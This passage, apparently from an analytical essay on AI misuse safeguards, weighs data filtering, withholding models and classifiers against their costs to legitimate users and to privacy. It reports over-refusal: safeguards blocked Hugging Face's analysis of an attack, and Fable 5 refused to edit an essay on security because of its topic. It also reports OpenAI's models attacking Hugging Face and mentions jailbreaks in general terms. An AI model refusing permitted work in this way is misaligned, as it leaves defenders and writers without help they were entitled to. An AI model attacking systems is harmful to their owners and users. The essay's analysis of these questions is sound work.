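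But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering would therefore be more likely to stop a beginner who depends on the model for the information than an expert who has the right papers and wants help applying them. The models were also tiny by frontier standards, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing information from the biology left in its training data.

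Filtering would make little difference unless open-model developers adopted it widely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. Anyone who has already downloaded an unfiltered model can keep using it.

### Withholding a model

A company can also withhold a model from the public or limit it to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This prevents most jailbreaks because ordinary attackers can't send the model prompts. They would first have to steal the model or a vetted user's account.

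The drawback is that everyone else loses the model too, including unvetted defenders and people who want it for translation or tax returns. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Schneier on Security presents this as evidence that restrictions favour attackers. It is at least evidence that vetting in advance misses some legitimate defenders, since a company may not know it needs access until an attack is under way. Both OpenAI and Anthropic already run access programmes, and a fast emergency route into them would have solved this particular problem.

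Withholding a new ability makes most sense for a short period after a model gains it, while defenders can use it to repair software and attackers have no equivalent. Once a good open model has caught up, the restriction mostly hinders people who follow the rules. Anthropic would also have to keep loosening its classifiers as open models improve, or the classifiers would keep blocking work that anyone can do elsewhere.

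The case for keeping restrictions is stronger in biology. Defenders can't repair people's immune systems in six months, and even a few months' delay means fewer opportunities for somebody to cause a catastrophe. But restricting one company's model achieves little once an unfiltered open model gives attackers the same help.

### What safeguards cost

Most of the people a good classifier interrupts have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of real requests, or 500 in a million. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, at most ten of those 500 flags are correct and at least 490 are false alarms. Those false alarms could be justified if the classifiers stopped ten serious attacks, but they would be harder to justify if the ten attackers switched to GLM-5.3.

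The false alarms also mostly affect people in a few professions, such as biology and security. Even writing about security can trigger the safeguards. Schneier says that Fable 5 refused to edit the essay about the OpenAI hack because of its topic and passed it to a weaker model.

Refusals may hinder defenders more than attackers, because a criminal can rely on jailbreaks, while a bank's security team can't base its work on breaking the provider's rules. Programmes for verified users reduce this disadvantage but don't remove it, since small companies and volunteers who maintain open-source software may find it harder to qualify.

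Monitoring reduces users' privacy. The conversations that Anthropic stores to look for misuse may contain a company's unreleased code or a patient's symptoms, and someone who broke into Anthropic's systems might be able to steal them.
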